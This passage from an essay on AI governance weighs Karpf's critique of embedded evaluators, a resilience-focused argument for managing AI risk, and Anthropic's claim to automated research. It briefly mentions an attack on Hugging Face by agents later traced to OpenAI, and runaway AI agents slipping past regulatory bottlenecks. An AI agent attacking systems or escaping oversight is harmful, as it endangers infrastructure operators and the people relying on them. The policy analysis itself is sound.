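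Karpf's best point is that embedded evaluators lack the legal backing of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares them. He adds that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid equally well by the company's backers will hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

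The law Amodei proposed in November would provide that backing. It would not solve the pay problem, though. Bank supervisors have such backing, but they still earn less than bankers and sometimes go to work for them.

Karpf also objects on principle to letting the industry shape its own regulation, and even a very good plan from Amodei would not answer that objection. Amodei accepts part of the principle, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. But if companies keep their present pace until that debate is over, their executives will still have set the pace.

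### Resilience instead of restraint

On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that both sides pay too much attention to how fast AI's abilities grow. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They consider resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence today, and think it should become central to managing the risks. They announced a research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions.

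They use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they would look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient. If trials are the main obstacle, a year's delay in AI would cause fewer deaths than the calculation at the start of this section assumes.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, slowing a few companies can't be the main protection, and hospitals, banks and power companies need to be ready for attacks no matter who built the model. The attack on Hugging Face gives their view some support, because Hugging Face's staff cut the agents off a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

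Resilience may no longer be so neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to it. But researchers at the Carnegie Endowment still see a large gap. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This gap is also a reason to slow down, because engineers need time to strengthen these systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

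They are less worried than Amodei about AI that improves itself, though they take the possibility seriously. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. On the day they published their essay, Anthropic said in its filing that it had met its own threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory's work before it can write a good paper alone. But Anthropic's finding is more relevant to the pace of development, since a company needs better models rather than publishable papers.

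The main published criticism is of an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence against its conclusions. The reply's more serious objection is that the comparison understates how much superintelligent AI could change and how urgent work on alignment and governance is.

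The bottlenecks are another problem for the resilience position. Regulators, professional standards and slow organisations delay people who ask for permission, such as a company testing a drug, but they do much less to delay criminals or runaway AI agents. AI's harms could therefore arrive well before its benefits. Resilience is a good answer to cyberattacks and most accidents, but nobody could recover from human extinction, so if AI could cause it, people would have to prevent it the first time.
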